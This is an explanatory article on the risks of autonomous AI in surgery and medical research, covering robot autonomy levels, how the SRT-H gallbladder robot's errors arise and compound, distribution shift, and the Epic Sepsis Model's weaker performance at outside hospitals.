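# Risks of superhuman AI in surgery and medical research: failure modes, validation and human oversight

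## What AI does in surgery and medical research today

Surgeons and medical researchers use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, predict complications, guide instruments and, more recently, plan experiments. Most of these systems help a person who could do the job without them, but a few do part of the job themselves. On some narrow tasks, their developers report better results than trained people achieve. Medicine protects patients largely by having one qualified person check another's work, and this protects them less when the person checking is worse at the task than the AI system.

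### Four uses

Software that advises or guides a surgeon never touches the patient. It might mark a suspicious spot on a chest scan, estimate the risk of a lung operation, or show on live video where it is safe to cut during a gallbladder removal. Petrella and Rizzo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, cite programs that find up to 94.6% of lung nodules on low-dose scans, often matching or beating radiologists. They add that most lung-screening models lack robust external validation, meaning tests on patients or sites not used to build them. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) describes the impact of AI on surgery as limited so far, because developers train models on too few operations, often only dozens.

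In hospitals, "robotic surgery" usually means surgery with a robot that a surgeon controls. With the da Vinci system, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical, the surgeon sits at a console, watches a 3D picture from inside the body and moves a pair of handles. The robot's arms copy those movements on a smaller scale. Nagy and Haidegger reported in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (2022) that by early 2022 hospitals had installed almost 7,000 da Vinci units and surgeons had used them for more than 10 million procedures. The console can be far from the patient, but the surgeon still performs the operation. In October 2026 a surgeon in Florida removed a man's prostate from 35 miles away, according to WSVN's *66-year-old man undergoes groundbreaking remote robotic surgery near Orlando* (2026).

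Other robots carry out steps themselves. Think Surgical's TSolution One prepares bone for a hip or knee implant. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) describes how planning software designs the procedure around the patient's anatomy, and the robot then mills the bone while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool. The surgeon reviews the plan beforehand and can stop the work, but does not guide the cutting tool by hand.

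Research agents are AI systems that carry out several steps of research, such as reading papers, analysing data and planning experiments. Much of this happens entirely on a computer, but in one recent case an agent also controlled physical equipment. NDTV's *An AI Agent Just Performed A Brain Operation* describes how Gabriel Ocana-Santero, who runs the company Exin Therapeutics, gave an agent a mouse model of epilepsy and a spreadsheet of 19 possible gene therapies. The agent picked a therapy, used scientific papers to work out which part of the brain to target, calculated the coordinates and drove a motorised rig that made the injection. A human surgeon opened the skull, and a veterinarian approved every irreversible step and held a switch that could cut power to the motors.

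At one point, manual movements had put the controller out of sync with the rig. The calculated target was at 34 mm on an axis that ended at 30 mm, so the safety checks blocked the move. The agent stopped retrying, and the team corrected the code by hand. All this is Ocana-Santero's own account, posted on X, and it is too early to know whether the injection reduces seizures. The safety checks and the camera could catch a misplaced needle or a bleed, but not a badly chosen therapy, which only later evidence would reveal.

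### Levels of autonomy

Surgical engineers grade the autonomy of robots from 0 to 5, on a scale adapted from the one for self-driving vehicles. The level names below are the ones Nagy and Haidegger use. Other writers use slightly different names, such as "conditional autonomy" for level 3.

| Level | Name | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Nothing; the surgeon does everything | Keyhole surgery with hand-held instruments |
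| 1 | Robot assistance | Moves as the surgeon moves it | da Vinci |
| 2 | Task-level autonomy | Carries out one preprogrammed task | AquaBeam, a waterjet that removes prostate tissue along a planned map |
| 3 | Supervised autonomy | Generates a plan for the individual patient and carries it out after the surgeon's review | TSolution One |
| 4 | High-level autonomy | Makes decisions in the procedure while a surgeon supervises | Disputed; laser eye surgery is one candidate |
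| 5 | Full autonomy | Works with no surgeon involved | No surgical robot; the pacemaker is a proposed parallel |

Almost all the surgical robots on the American market rank near the bottom of the scale. Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 records from the databases of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale, and identified 49 surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023. They placed 42 of them (86%) at level 1, four (8%) at level 2, three (6%) at level 3 and none at level 4 or 5. Besides TSolution One, the level 3 robots are one that positions the needle guide for prostate biopsies and one that harvests hair follicles for transplants. Only 19 of the 49 robots, including all three at level 3, had accompanying clinical test data.

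These figures count robot models and only run to December 2023. A count of operations would probably put an even larger share at level 1, because so many da Vinci systems are in use.

A robot's level on the scale does not show how much AI it contains. Only two of the 49 robots had machine-learning features in their FDA submissions. The makers of three more advertised such features on their websites, although the FDA summaries did not mention them. TSolution One is at level 3, with no machine learning described in its FDA summary or on its maker's website. The safety record of today's more autonomous robots therefore comes mostly from machines that follow programmed rules, and it may be of little use in judging robots that learn their movements from data.

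### A dispute over grading

Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, argue that level 4 has been in ordinary clinical use for years. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine. Lasers then cut a flap and reshape the tissue beneath it in a programmed sequence while the surgeon supervises. Gumbs and colleagues put robotic bone milling at level 4 on the same grounds, one level higher than Lee and colleagues do. They describe the cardiac pacemaker as level 5 "in all but name", since it senses, decides and acts for years with no clinician involved.

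A grade of 4 is partly right, because the machine does the cutting and a supervising surgeon may have very little time to react if it cuts wrongly. But the grade doesn't show that a person set the plan.

IEC/TR 60601-4-1, a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, describes autonomy in finer detail, by who performs each of four functions: generating an option, selecting an option, executing it and monitoring it. In laser eye surgery, as Gumbs and colleagues describe it, the surgeon generates and selects the option, the laser executes it and the surgeon monitors. In bone milling with TSolution One, the software generates the plan, the surgeon accepts it, the robot executes it and the surgeon monitors. Both systems are rated 4, although the machine performs one function in the eye surgery and two in the bone milling.

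Lee and colleagues say a robot reaches level 3 when it can generate a strategy for the individual patient. By that test, laser eye surgery would be at about level 2, alongside the prostate waterjet. The laser's rating differs by two levels depending on whether the grader considers who makes the cut or who plans it.

The four functions also apply to research agents, which the surgical scale was not designed to cover. In the mouse experiment, the agent generated and selected the treatment plan, the rig executed the injection, and the agent and the veterinarian both monitored it. The veterinarian could veto a step but did not choose among the 19 therapies.

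Neither grading system measures danger. Lee and colleagues concede that risk depends on the procedure, and Nagy and Haidegger propose two further scales to use alongside autonomy. One covers the surroundings, from a plastic training model to living tissue that moves and changes shape, and the other covers the task, from moving pegs on a board to stopping an acute bleed. A level 3 robot milling rigid bone may well face an easier problem than a level 2 robot stitching bowel.

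### What counts as superhuman

Superhuman performance means better results than qualified human experts on a stated task, under stated conditions. A claim of superhuman performance is nearly meaningless if it doesn't specify the task, the comparison group and the conditions.

ARISE is a Chinese robot for injections inside the eye. Quast reports in *No Hands on Deck*, a law firm's survey of the field, that it succeeded in every trial on pig eyes outside the body and in live animals. It reduced positioning errors by about 80% compared with injection by hand and by about 55% compared with a robot under human control. If the people it was compared with were experts, its needle placement in animal eyes may well be superhuman. These results are no evidence that ARISE could deal with a torn retina or recognise a patient who should not have the injection.

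Nagy and Haidegger point out that speed tends to track skill in human surgeons but is less closely tied to quality in a machine, so a robot can be fast and still do the job badly. Even death rates can mislead as a measure of skill, because an expert may take on the high-risk patients whom a beginner avoids.

If a hospital used such a robot on people, its patients would have older and more diseased eyes than the animals did. This would be an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to train or test a system and the cases it is used on. Validation is evidence that a system does what its makers intend, for the patients and conditions they intend it for. Human oversight means the arrangements that let a person monitor, correct, stop or refuse what a system does, such as the veterinarian's power switch.

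### Where things stand in late 2026

Surgeons still control operations in hospitals, as *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported in September. News of robotic "firsts" can obscure this. In December 2025, for example, UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Research Leads to World’s First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery* (2025) announced the first human trial of its kind, but a surgeon sat at the controls.

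In July 2026, a team at the University of California San Diego reported that it had removed gallbladders from two live pigs with humanoid robots. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) explains that one senior surgeon moved the instruments from a console in both operations, which is level 1 on the scale above. This case is the most open to misreading. ABC News' headline, *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026), credited the robots with the operations.

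The robots were Unitree G1s, a commercial general-purpose model, holding keyhole instruments designed for human hands. The surgeon's active time at the console was 56 minutes in the first operation and 32 in the second. Staff had to recalibrate or reposition the robot eight times in the first operation and four times in the second. No clip applier fitted the robot, so the surgeons clipped the duct and tied off the artery by conventional keyhole surgery. The second pig had a minor bile spill and some bleeding from the liver bed, which the team controlled. Four members of the surgical team gave the system an average rating of 2.5 out of 5 for readiness for clinical use.

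UC San Diego's announcement, *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, describes the robots more favourably than the study does. It says two humanoids worked side by side in one of the two operations. Liang and colleagues report that a second robot briefly held the camera and pulled back tissue in the first operation, but that a human assistant did most of this work in both. The announcement also reports the view of one of the senior surgeons that a humanoid is just as precise as a specialised surgical robot. In the study's bench tests, the humanoid's error was about 1.3 mm on straight lines but about 10 mm on circles, compared with roughly 1 mm for robots in clinical use.

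After only a few minutes' practice with each system, 13 surgeons averaged 85 out of 100 on a standard peg-moving exercise with the humanoid, compared with 98 with a da Vinci and 70 with hand-held instruments. In this exercise, the humanoid was an improvement over hand-held instruments but not over the da Vinci.

Robots that operate autonomously on soft tissue have reached animal testing. SRT-H, from Johns Hopkins University, succeeded on eight out of eight pig gallbladders outside the body (ex vivo), according to an abstract that Medical Brief reprinted. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) says its robot has since pulled back tissue, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel autonomously in a live animal (in vivo).

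Shanghai MicroPort MedBot claims that its Toumai robot performed nearly all of an operation on a live pig without human control in December 2025 and got 88% of the steps right at the first attempt, Firstpost reported. Quast found no peer-reviewed paper on the test, and the company said the system was not approved for human use.

News and web searches up to October 2026 turned up no first-in-human trial of autonomous soft-tissue surgery. Some machines do already act on patients' soft tissue: waterjet systems remove prostate tissue, transplant robots harvest hair follicles and lasers reshape the cornea. Each works on a small target and does one kind of task. No trial yet seems to have had a robot choose its own movements while operating on a patient's internal organs, which slide, bleed and change shape as it cuts.

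## How an autonomous surgical robot works and where errors enter

An autonomous surgical robot works in a loop. Cameras film the tissue, software interprets the images and chooses the next action, motors move the instruments, and new images show the result. An error can enter at any of these points. The robot may correct it on the next pass, or may continue from a wrong starting point.

SRT-H, a Johns Hopkins robot, succeeded on eight pig gallbladders outside the body. It is a good case to follow through the loop because its developers have published both the design and the training data. The robot handles one phase of a gallbladder removal, clipping and cutting the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery, which carries blood. People clear the tissue around these tubes beforehand. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, fairly describe the robot as having "step-level autonomy".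 ZME Science's headline, *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation With Zero Help From Humans*, claims much more.

### How SRT-H chooses and makes a movement

SRT-H uses two policies, which in robotics are models that use sensor data to decide what the robot does next. The team trained both by imitation learning, in which a model learns to reproduce recorded human demonstrations. The high-level policy gives instructions in ordinary language, and the low-level policy turns them into movement.

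*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a newsletter summary of the study, gives the timing. Every three seconds, the high-level policy processes the five most recent frames from the endoscope, the main surgical camera. It then produces three outputs:

- a task instruction, such as "place second clip on left tube"
- a corrective instruction, such as "move right arm to the right"
- a correction flag, which is either true or false

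The low-level policy receives the corrective instruction if the flag is true and the task instruction otherwise. It combines that instruction with images from the endoscope and two small cameras on the instruments to generate roughly the next two seconds of movement.

The phase has 17 tasks. The robot grasps the gallbladder, then places three clips on the left tube and cuts between them, returning to a home position after each action. It then does the same on the right tube. It pauses whenever a person has to load a new clip or swap the clip applier for scissors.

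SRT-H completed all 17 tasks on each of eight organs that had not appeared in its training data. It corrected itself about six times per operation, according to ZME Science. The team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), shows three of these corrections. In one, the clip applier approached both tubes, and a corrective instruction redirected it to a single tube. In another, the applier overshot the tube, and in the third, the gripper missed the gallbladder.

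The team also tested four reduced versions of the system: one without corrective instructions, one without the instrument cameras, one without the extra training in which people correct the high-level policy as it runs, and one with a single policy instead of two. It compared them on success, duration and recovery from errors, and concluded that the two-level design improved recovery. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a systematic review, cites similar evidence from suturing, where a two-level system tested only in simulation completed more than half of its attempts and single policies failed.

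### Mistaken anatomy

SRT-H's instructions refer to a "left tube" and a "right tube". *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the paper that released the robot's training data, describes the left tube as "typically" the duct and the right one as "typically" the artery. The robot clips and cuts both in the same way, so confusing them would probably do little harm. The dangerous mistake in gallbladder surgery is to cut a third structure, such as the main bile duct, after mistaking it for the cystic duct.

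Surgeons guard against this by clearing the tissue until they can see exactly two tubes entering the gallbladder, which is called the critical view of safety. For the training recordings, people did this clearing in advance. The researchers also left out about 10% of the organs because the artery crossed the duct or branched. Every remaining recording therefore showed two separable tubes, and the right action was always to cut both. A policy trained on these recordings has had no examples of when not to cut. This gap is much larger than a misplaced clip, and the eight successes do not test for it unless some of those organs had unusual anatomy.

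### The wrong step, or the right step too early

In offline tests, the high-level policy predicted the next task correctly 97% of the time and the correction flag 95% of the time. It chose the right corrective instruction, out of 18 possible movements, only 70% of the time. A wrong correction usually matters little because a new instruction follows three seconds later, but the robot could close a pair of scissors in that time.

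Such systems may have more trouble carrying out a step than choosing it, though. *SutureBot* (2025) tested robotic suturing with a similar two-level design, in which the high-level policy identified the right task about 89% of the time. The results barely changed when a human operator gave the instructions instead, so the robot's difficulties seem to have been mostly in carrying them out.

A robot can also get the order of steps wrong within a single task. In *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a robot assisted with bowel surgery at a hospital research centre in Dresden. The surgeon pointed to a spot on the bowel, and the robot had to grasp it, wait until the surgeon had hold of the other end, and then pull the bowel straight. A large general-purpose robot model, π0.5, often started to pull before it had a secure grip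 or before the surgeon was ready. It failed all 20 trials on a plastic replica of the abdomen. A small model with a separate sub-network for each phase of the task succeeded in 17 out of 20 trials, compared with 10 for the same model without the sub-networks.

### Depth, force and delay

It is easier to locate an object within a camera image than to judge its distance from the camera. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, trained four policies to grasp a trailing surgical thread above a silicone pad. The policies succeeded in 50–75% of trials. In 20–35% of trials, they failed because they reached too far or not far enough, and more demonstrations did not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues attribute these errors to the limits of what the cameras can detect, so more training of the same kind may not help.

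SRT-H uses cameras on its instruments to improve its depth perception. These cameras are too bulky to fit through the small openings of keyhole surgery, as ZME Science points out, so a version for patients would need smaller cameras or another source of depth information. Mazza's team worked without instrument cameras from the start. In its first attempts on live pigs, some grasps evidently failed because the robot lacked depth information.

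A depth error easily leads to a force error. An instrument that goes too far presses on or tears the tissue behind its target, and one that stops short gets a shallow grip and slips when it pulls. The data Hansen and colleagues describe consist of video, instrument positions and joint angles, with no force measurements, so SRT-H can estimate how hard it is pulling only from images. Surgeons at most da Vinci consoles also judge force largely by eye, so the lack of force measurements doesn't rule out the design, but surgeons have years of experience of how tissue looks just before it tears.

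Bleeding is a harder problem. Blood from a cut artery can cover the view within the three seconds between instructions, and blood that collects outside the picture does not appear in the robot's inputs. None of SRT-H's 17 tasks is to stop a bleed, so even if the high-level policy noticed one immediately, a person would have to take over.

### How errors compound

Long operations multiply small error rates. Suppose that each task succeeds at the first attempt with probability *p*, that the robot recovers from a share *r* of its failures, and that there are *n* tasks. The chance that the whole sequence succeeds is then

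[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]ⁿ

If a robot has a 95% chance of completing each of 17 tasks and can't recover from failures, its chance of completing all of them is 0.95¹⁷, or 42%. If it recovers from 90% of its failures, only 0.5% of tasks fail for good, and its chance of overall success rises to 0.995¹⁷, or 92%. These figures are illustrations, not measurements of SRT-H, but the large gain from recovery is why its developers put so much work into it. SRT-H's eight successes in a row would have been extremely unlikely at a true success rate of 42%.

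The formula assumes that the outcome of one task does not change the odds for the others, but in practice failures cluster. In the 20 trials of the small model without sub-networks, Mazza and colleagues counted 16 successful reaches, 13 successful grasps and 12 successful retractions. Multiplying the three rates predicts success in 31% of trials. The robot completed the whole task in 50%, because many of the failures fell in the same trials.

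So if failures cluster, 42% is too pessimistic. But clustering also makes the assumed 90% recovery rate doubtful, because the cause of a failure can also interfere with the correction. In SRT-H, the same high-level policy uses images from the same camera to choose the task and set the correction flag. If it misidentifies another structure as the left tube, there is no independent check to trigger the flag.

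The recovery figure also assumes that a failed attempt leaves the tissue unchanged. This holds for a missed grasp, since the gripper can open and try again, but a failed cut alters the tissue. If the robot can't recover from failures in the two cutting tasks out of 17, the chance of overall success falls from 92% to 84%, which doubles the failure rate. Clips lock when they close, so a misplaced clip may also be hard to undo.

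| Assumption, with each task 95% likely to succeed at first attempt | Chance that all 17 succeed |
|---|---|
| No recovery | 42% |
| Recovery from 90% of failures in every task | 92% |
| The same, but no recovery in the two cuts | 84% |
| The same, but no recovery in the two cuts or the six clips | 63% |

All three corrections on the project page came before any lasting damage. A check just before the scissors close is therefore far more useful than one just after. The calculation also gives every failure the same weight, although a failed grasp delays the operation by a few seconds and a wrong cut can permanently injure a patient.

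Testing each step separately can hide how errors compound. In the *SutureBot* trials, a person reset the system by hand after every failed task, so each task began from a good position. This is a sensible way to find out which task is hardest, but in an operation the robot would have to start the next task from wherever the failed one left it.

### What a robot inherits from its demonstrators

SRT-H learned from demonstrations by two research assistants without clinical jobs, whom a surgical resident had trained, although ZME Science describes it as having watched human surgeons. Hansen and colleagues report that the assistants recorded about 13,200 ordinary demonstrations and 5,200 recoveries on 34 pig organs, some 20 hours in all. One assistant recorded about 94% of the demonstrations, covering 31 of the 34 organs, so SRT-H has largely learned one person's way of clipping and cutting.

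The researchers also wanted to use each organ many times, so in most demonstrations they disabled the catch on the clips and left the scissors slightly open. They closed a working clip or made a real cut only in the last repetition. For the other cutting demonstrations, they calculated the closing movement afterwards and added it to the data. The robot therefore had many examples of where to place the scissors but few of how tissue behaves when the blades close.

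The recoveries have a similar limit. The demonstrators deliberately put the instruments in a bad position, such as beside the tube, and then recorded the way back. This can teach a robot to cope with its own mistakes, which perfect demonstrations cannot do, but the recordings cover only failures that someone thought of and could stage on a dead organ.

A robot trained by imitation may well move better than the people it copied. In a preliminary comparison, SRT-H moved its instruments along shorter and smoother paths than an expert surgeon did, although it took about 41% longer. Both performed the motions without clipping or cutting, so the comparison measured movement and not the surgical result. It is less clear how a robot could acquire better judgement than its demonstrators about situations that its recordings don't contain.

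More data of this kind is expensive, because each demonstration needs a robot, an operator and tissue. In *Surgical WAM*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this expense by using ordinary surgical video, which hospitals already have in quantity. They first trained a model to predict what a surgical scene will look like next, then used a fixed set of demonstrations to teach it to control a robot. The average success rate on four simulated tasks rose from 63.5% to 77.8%. Video of real operations would include bleeding and unusual anatomy, but so far the method has controlled a robot only in simulation.

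### When the reward misses the patient

Reinforcement learning is the main alternative to imitation. A policy tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. Training makes the actions that earn higher rewards more likely. The policy can find movements that no person demonstrated, so reinforcement learning is a more plausible route to superhuman skill than imitation. However, training optimizes whatever the reward measures, and the reward can leave out much of what matters to a patient.

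*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) tests surgical policies in computer-generated video. A clipping task succeeds if the clip stays on the tube and the instruments withdraw as planned. A cut succeeds if the scissors close between the second and third clips. People use these criteria to label the videos, and they are reasonable for that purpose. But a reward built from them would give full marks to a clip that held for the length of the video and let bile leak two days later.

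A score can also miss damage done during an attempt. In the Dresden bowel trials, two medical students and a surgical resident judged only the last frame of each attempt, when a bowel that the robot had pulled too hard could look fine. In two of the trials on pig bowel, the robot gripped two loops at once and still completed the retraction. The raters marked these as failures, but they might have counted as successes under an automatic reward for a straight, taut bowel.

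Designers can add penalties for force or for touching the wrong tissue, but a penalty works only if the simulator models the damage realistically. *Adaptive Control of the Redundant Axis of a Surgical Robot* cites an earlier policy that learned to stretch and cut soft material in a simulator. The policy cut accurately, but on real material it occasionally got tangled and pulled the material out of shape. Outcomes such as infection or lasting pain are even harder to penalize, because they appear long after the operation and no tissue simulator models them.

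### STAR and the Hong Kong robot

STAR, an earlier robot from the same Johns Hopkins group, avoided some of these problems by leaving less for a model to learn. In 2022 it operated on a live pig to sew two ends of bowel together (Ars Technica, *Experimental surgery performed by AI-driven surgical robot*, 2025). *At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked. Markers that glow in near-infrared light showed the robot where to stitch and how the tissue was moving. The robot timed its movements to the animal's breathing, and a force sensor controlled the tension on the thread. The robot offered several suture plans, and the surgeon picked one and could change it before the robot began.

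STAR therefore measured the position of the tissue and the force on it, both of which SRT-H has to infer from images. A person could also inspect STAR's plan before the first stitch. However, STAR needed special cameras, someone to place the markers, and hand-written rules for moving from one stage to the next, which cover only the situations its developers foresaw. SRT-H runs on an ordinary da Vinci robot without markers and can adapt to organs of different shapes, but nobody can inspect its intended path in advance in the same way. Its language instructions show which task it is attempting, but not exactly where the scissors will go.

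The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) took a third approach in its 2025 live-animal tests. Its robot estimates depth from the endoscope image alone, without markers or extra sensors. CUHK trained the control policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator, then transferred it to the real robot without further training. The developers say the robot coped with changes in lighting and tissue appearance. Their announcement shows that the robot can pull back tissue, pick up gauze and clip a vessel in a living animal, but it gives no count of attempts or failures, so the failure rate cannot be worked out from it. The robot performed these as separate tasks rather than as a chain of 17, so errors had little chance to compound, and this fits the developers' stated aim of giving the surgeon a "third hand".

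### What changes in a living body

SRT-H's training recordings were made on a bench, where the organ stayed still. A third robot arm held the gallbladder almost upright, a rack supported it from below and a clamp on the duct kept bile from running out. In a living patient, the tissue moves with every breath, cut vessels bleed and the camera lens fogs up. The robot still succeeded when the Johns Hopkins team changed its starting position and added red dye to imitate blood, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*. Dye tests whether the robot can handle a change of colour in the camera images, but it doesn't well up from a cut and hide the tubes, or get worse while the robot pauses, as real bleeding can.

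A dead organ also can't show whether the operation worked, because it can't leak bile into the abdomen a day later, become infected or heal badly. The eight successes mean that the clips and cuts were in the right places when the robot finished.

Developers have since tested robots with learned policies in live animals. The Dresden robot succeeded in 12 out of 15 attempts on pig bowel outside the body after training only on a plastic model. For live pigs, its developers have so far published only example runs. In September 2026, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* reported appendix removals in live rabbits. A surgeon had demonstrated the operation with hand-held instruments that recorded their own movements, so the developers did not need a robot to collect training data. The policy also controlled electrosurgery, which cuts and seals tissue with an electric current.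 The developers believe that no learned policy had done this in a living animal before.

This policy issued a new command five times a second. Its calculations typically took 24 milliseconds, well within the 200 available. The instruments never strayed more than 0.84 mm from the fixed point where they entered the body, and the system would have stopped at 5 mm. This is good evidence that delay and mechanical drift are manageable. It is weaker evidence about judgement, because the policy was in control for only 15 to 34 seconds in each completed operation.

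The policy made one attempt on each of four rabbits and completed three. In the fourth rabbit, the left arm was in an awkward joint position when the policy was due to take over. A fixed limit in the controller, rather than anything the policy had learned, stopped the robot before any of the policy's commands reached the tissue.

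## Why performance falls on new patients, hospitals and equipment

SRT-H learned to clip and cut by training on pig organs on a bench, and one research assistant recorded nearly all of its demonstrations. In a hospital, the cameras, anatomy and working habits would be different. Medical AI systems usually perform worse after changes like these, even when nothing in the software has broken.

### How the data can change

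Let X stand for what a system receives, such as a scan, and Y for what it has to predict, such as whether a patient's bowel will leak after surgery. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of each combination of the two. In this notation, distribution shift is:

P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_use(X, Y)

The joint distribution of X and Y equals both P(X) × P(Y | X) and P(Y) × P(X | Y), where the bar means "given". Any of these parts can change, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the main cases separate names.

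In a covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. If a hospital's new endoscopes show tissue in warmer colours, the images no longer look like the training images, although a surgeon would identify the same anatomy in them. A blurred lens, or more smoke than the training videos contained, can have the same effect.

In a label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not. A referral centre takes sicker patients, so more of them develop leaks, but a leak looks the same on a scan there as anywhere else.

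In a concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, so the same input now predicts something different. Suppose a model uses the length of an operation to predict complications. In keyhole surgery, a three-hour gallbladder removal may well mean that the surgeon ran into trouble. If the hospital then adopts a robotic technique that takes three hours even when nothing goes wrong, an operation of that length no longer suggests trouble.

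Real changes tend to mix these types. The robotic technique would also make operations longer, which changes P(X). *CPKD* (2025) describes software that recognises the stages of an operation to remove early tumours from the lining of the digestive tract. The software did worse on 95 videos from two outside centres than on the developers' own test videos. The developers attribute the drop to differences in tools and in the doctors' experience. New tools change the images, and a less experienced doctor may also work in a different order or at a different pace.

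### What an alarm means when a condition is rarer

Label shift can mislead doctors even when the usual accuracy figures don't fall. Sensitivity is the share of affected patients for whom an alarm sounds, and specificity is the share of unaffected patients for whom it stays silent. Suppose an alarm for bowel leaks has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity at two hospitals with 1,000 patients each.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
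|---|---|---|
| Patients with a leak | 100 (10%) | 20 (2%) |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 18 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Missed leaks | 10 | 2 |
| Chance that an alarm is correct | 50% | 16% |

The bottom row is the positive predictive value. An alarm multiplies the odds of a leak by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), which is 9 at both hospitals. This raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:1 in hospital A, but only from 1:49 to 9:49 in hospital B. A surgeon who moved from A to B and kept reoperating after every alarm would find no leak in about five out of six patients.

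### Shortcuts and underspecification

A system has learned a shortcut when it relies on something that merely accompanies the disease in its training data. Suppose a hospital does its hardest gallbladder operations in one room with its own brand of endoscope. A model for predicting bleeding could score well by recognising the endoscope. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists particular endoscopes, surgical teams and room layouts among the misleading cues in surgical video. *Utility of artificial intelligence in predicting clinical outcomes of angiographic procedures*, a review of AI for blood-vessel procedures, raises the same concern about a hospital's coding habits and image processing.

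Testing on other videos from the same hospital won't reveal the shortcut, because the hard operations in those videos were also filmed with that endoscope. Developers need cases in which the cue and the disease don't occur together, such as easy operations filmed with the same endoscope.

Underspecification is a more general problem: the training data fit many different models equally well, and nothing in the test scores shows which of them the developers have. Let *a* measure inflammation, which really does predict bleeding, and let *b* indicate the brand of endoscope. The model computes a risk score

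*s* = *w·a* + (1 − *w*)·*b*

If *a* and *b* are equal in every training and test case, every value of *w* gives the same scores. A model with *w* = 1 uses only the inflammation, and a model with *w* = 0 uses only the endoscope. At a hospital with only one brand of endoscope, *b* is the same for every patient, so the endoscope model gives them all the same score, while the inflammation model works as before.

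Even the random numbers that start the training can decide which model a developer gets. Picking the model with the best test score doesn't help, because the scores are tied. Developers can train several copies and compare them on data from elsewhere, but this will reveal a difference only if one cue sometimes appears without the other in those data.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-documented example of lost performance is the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can follow surgery. Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

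Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 27,697 University of Michigan patients, covering 38,455 hospital stays. Such models are usually judged by their AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In Michigan it was 0.63, as Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) note in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

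The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis (67%) and sent alerts for 18% of all stays, according to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. About one alert in eight was correct.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. The Michigan team used clinical criteria, and Epic used billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was imprecise. The fall from Epic's figures to 0.63 therefore reflects both a change of patients and a change in what counted as a correct answer.

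The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. This is close to a shortcut, since a doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection.

Performance was also poor at hospitals outside Michigan. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies covering 11 sites and found an AUROC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals, and was lowest at the two with the most sepsis, about 12% of patients. Prevalence alone does not change the AUROC, so sepsis was probably harder to recognise among the patients at those two hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites a wider range across external tests, from 0.47 to 0.83.

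In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital system can tune on its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed the new version through 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems that had each tuned it locally. The study compared the health systems at the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases in each.

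| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarms among patients without sepsis | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Chance that an alarm is correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites. But a hospital still can't use another hospital's settings. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

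Label shift alone does not explain the results in the table. MetroHealth's sepsis rate was less than half of Michigan's, so with Michigan's false-alarm rate, only about 6% of its alarms would have been correct. In fact, 20% were, because the model was much better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at recognising sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital than sepsis that develops on a ward, and that sepsis is harder to predict in complex patients at specialist centres.

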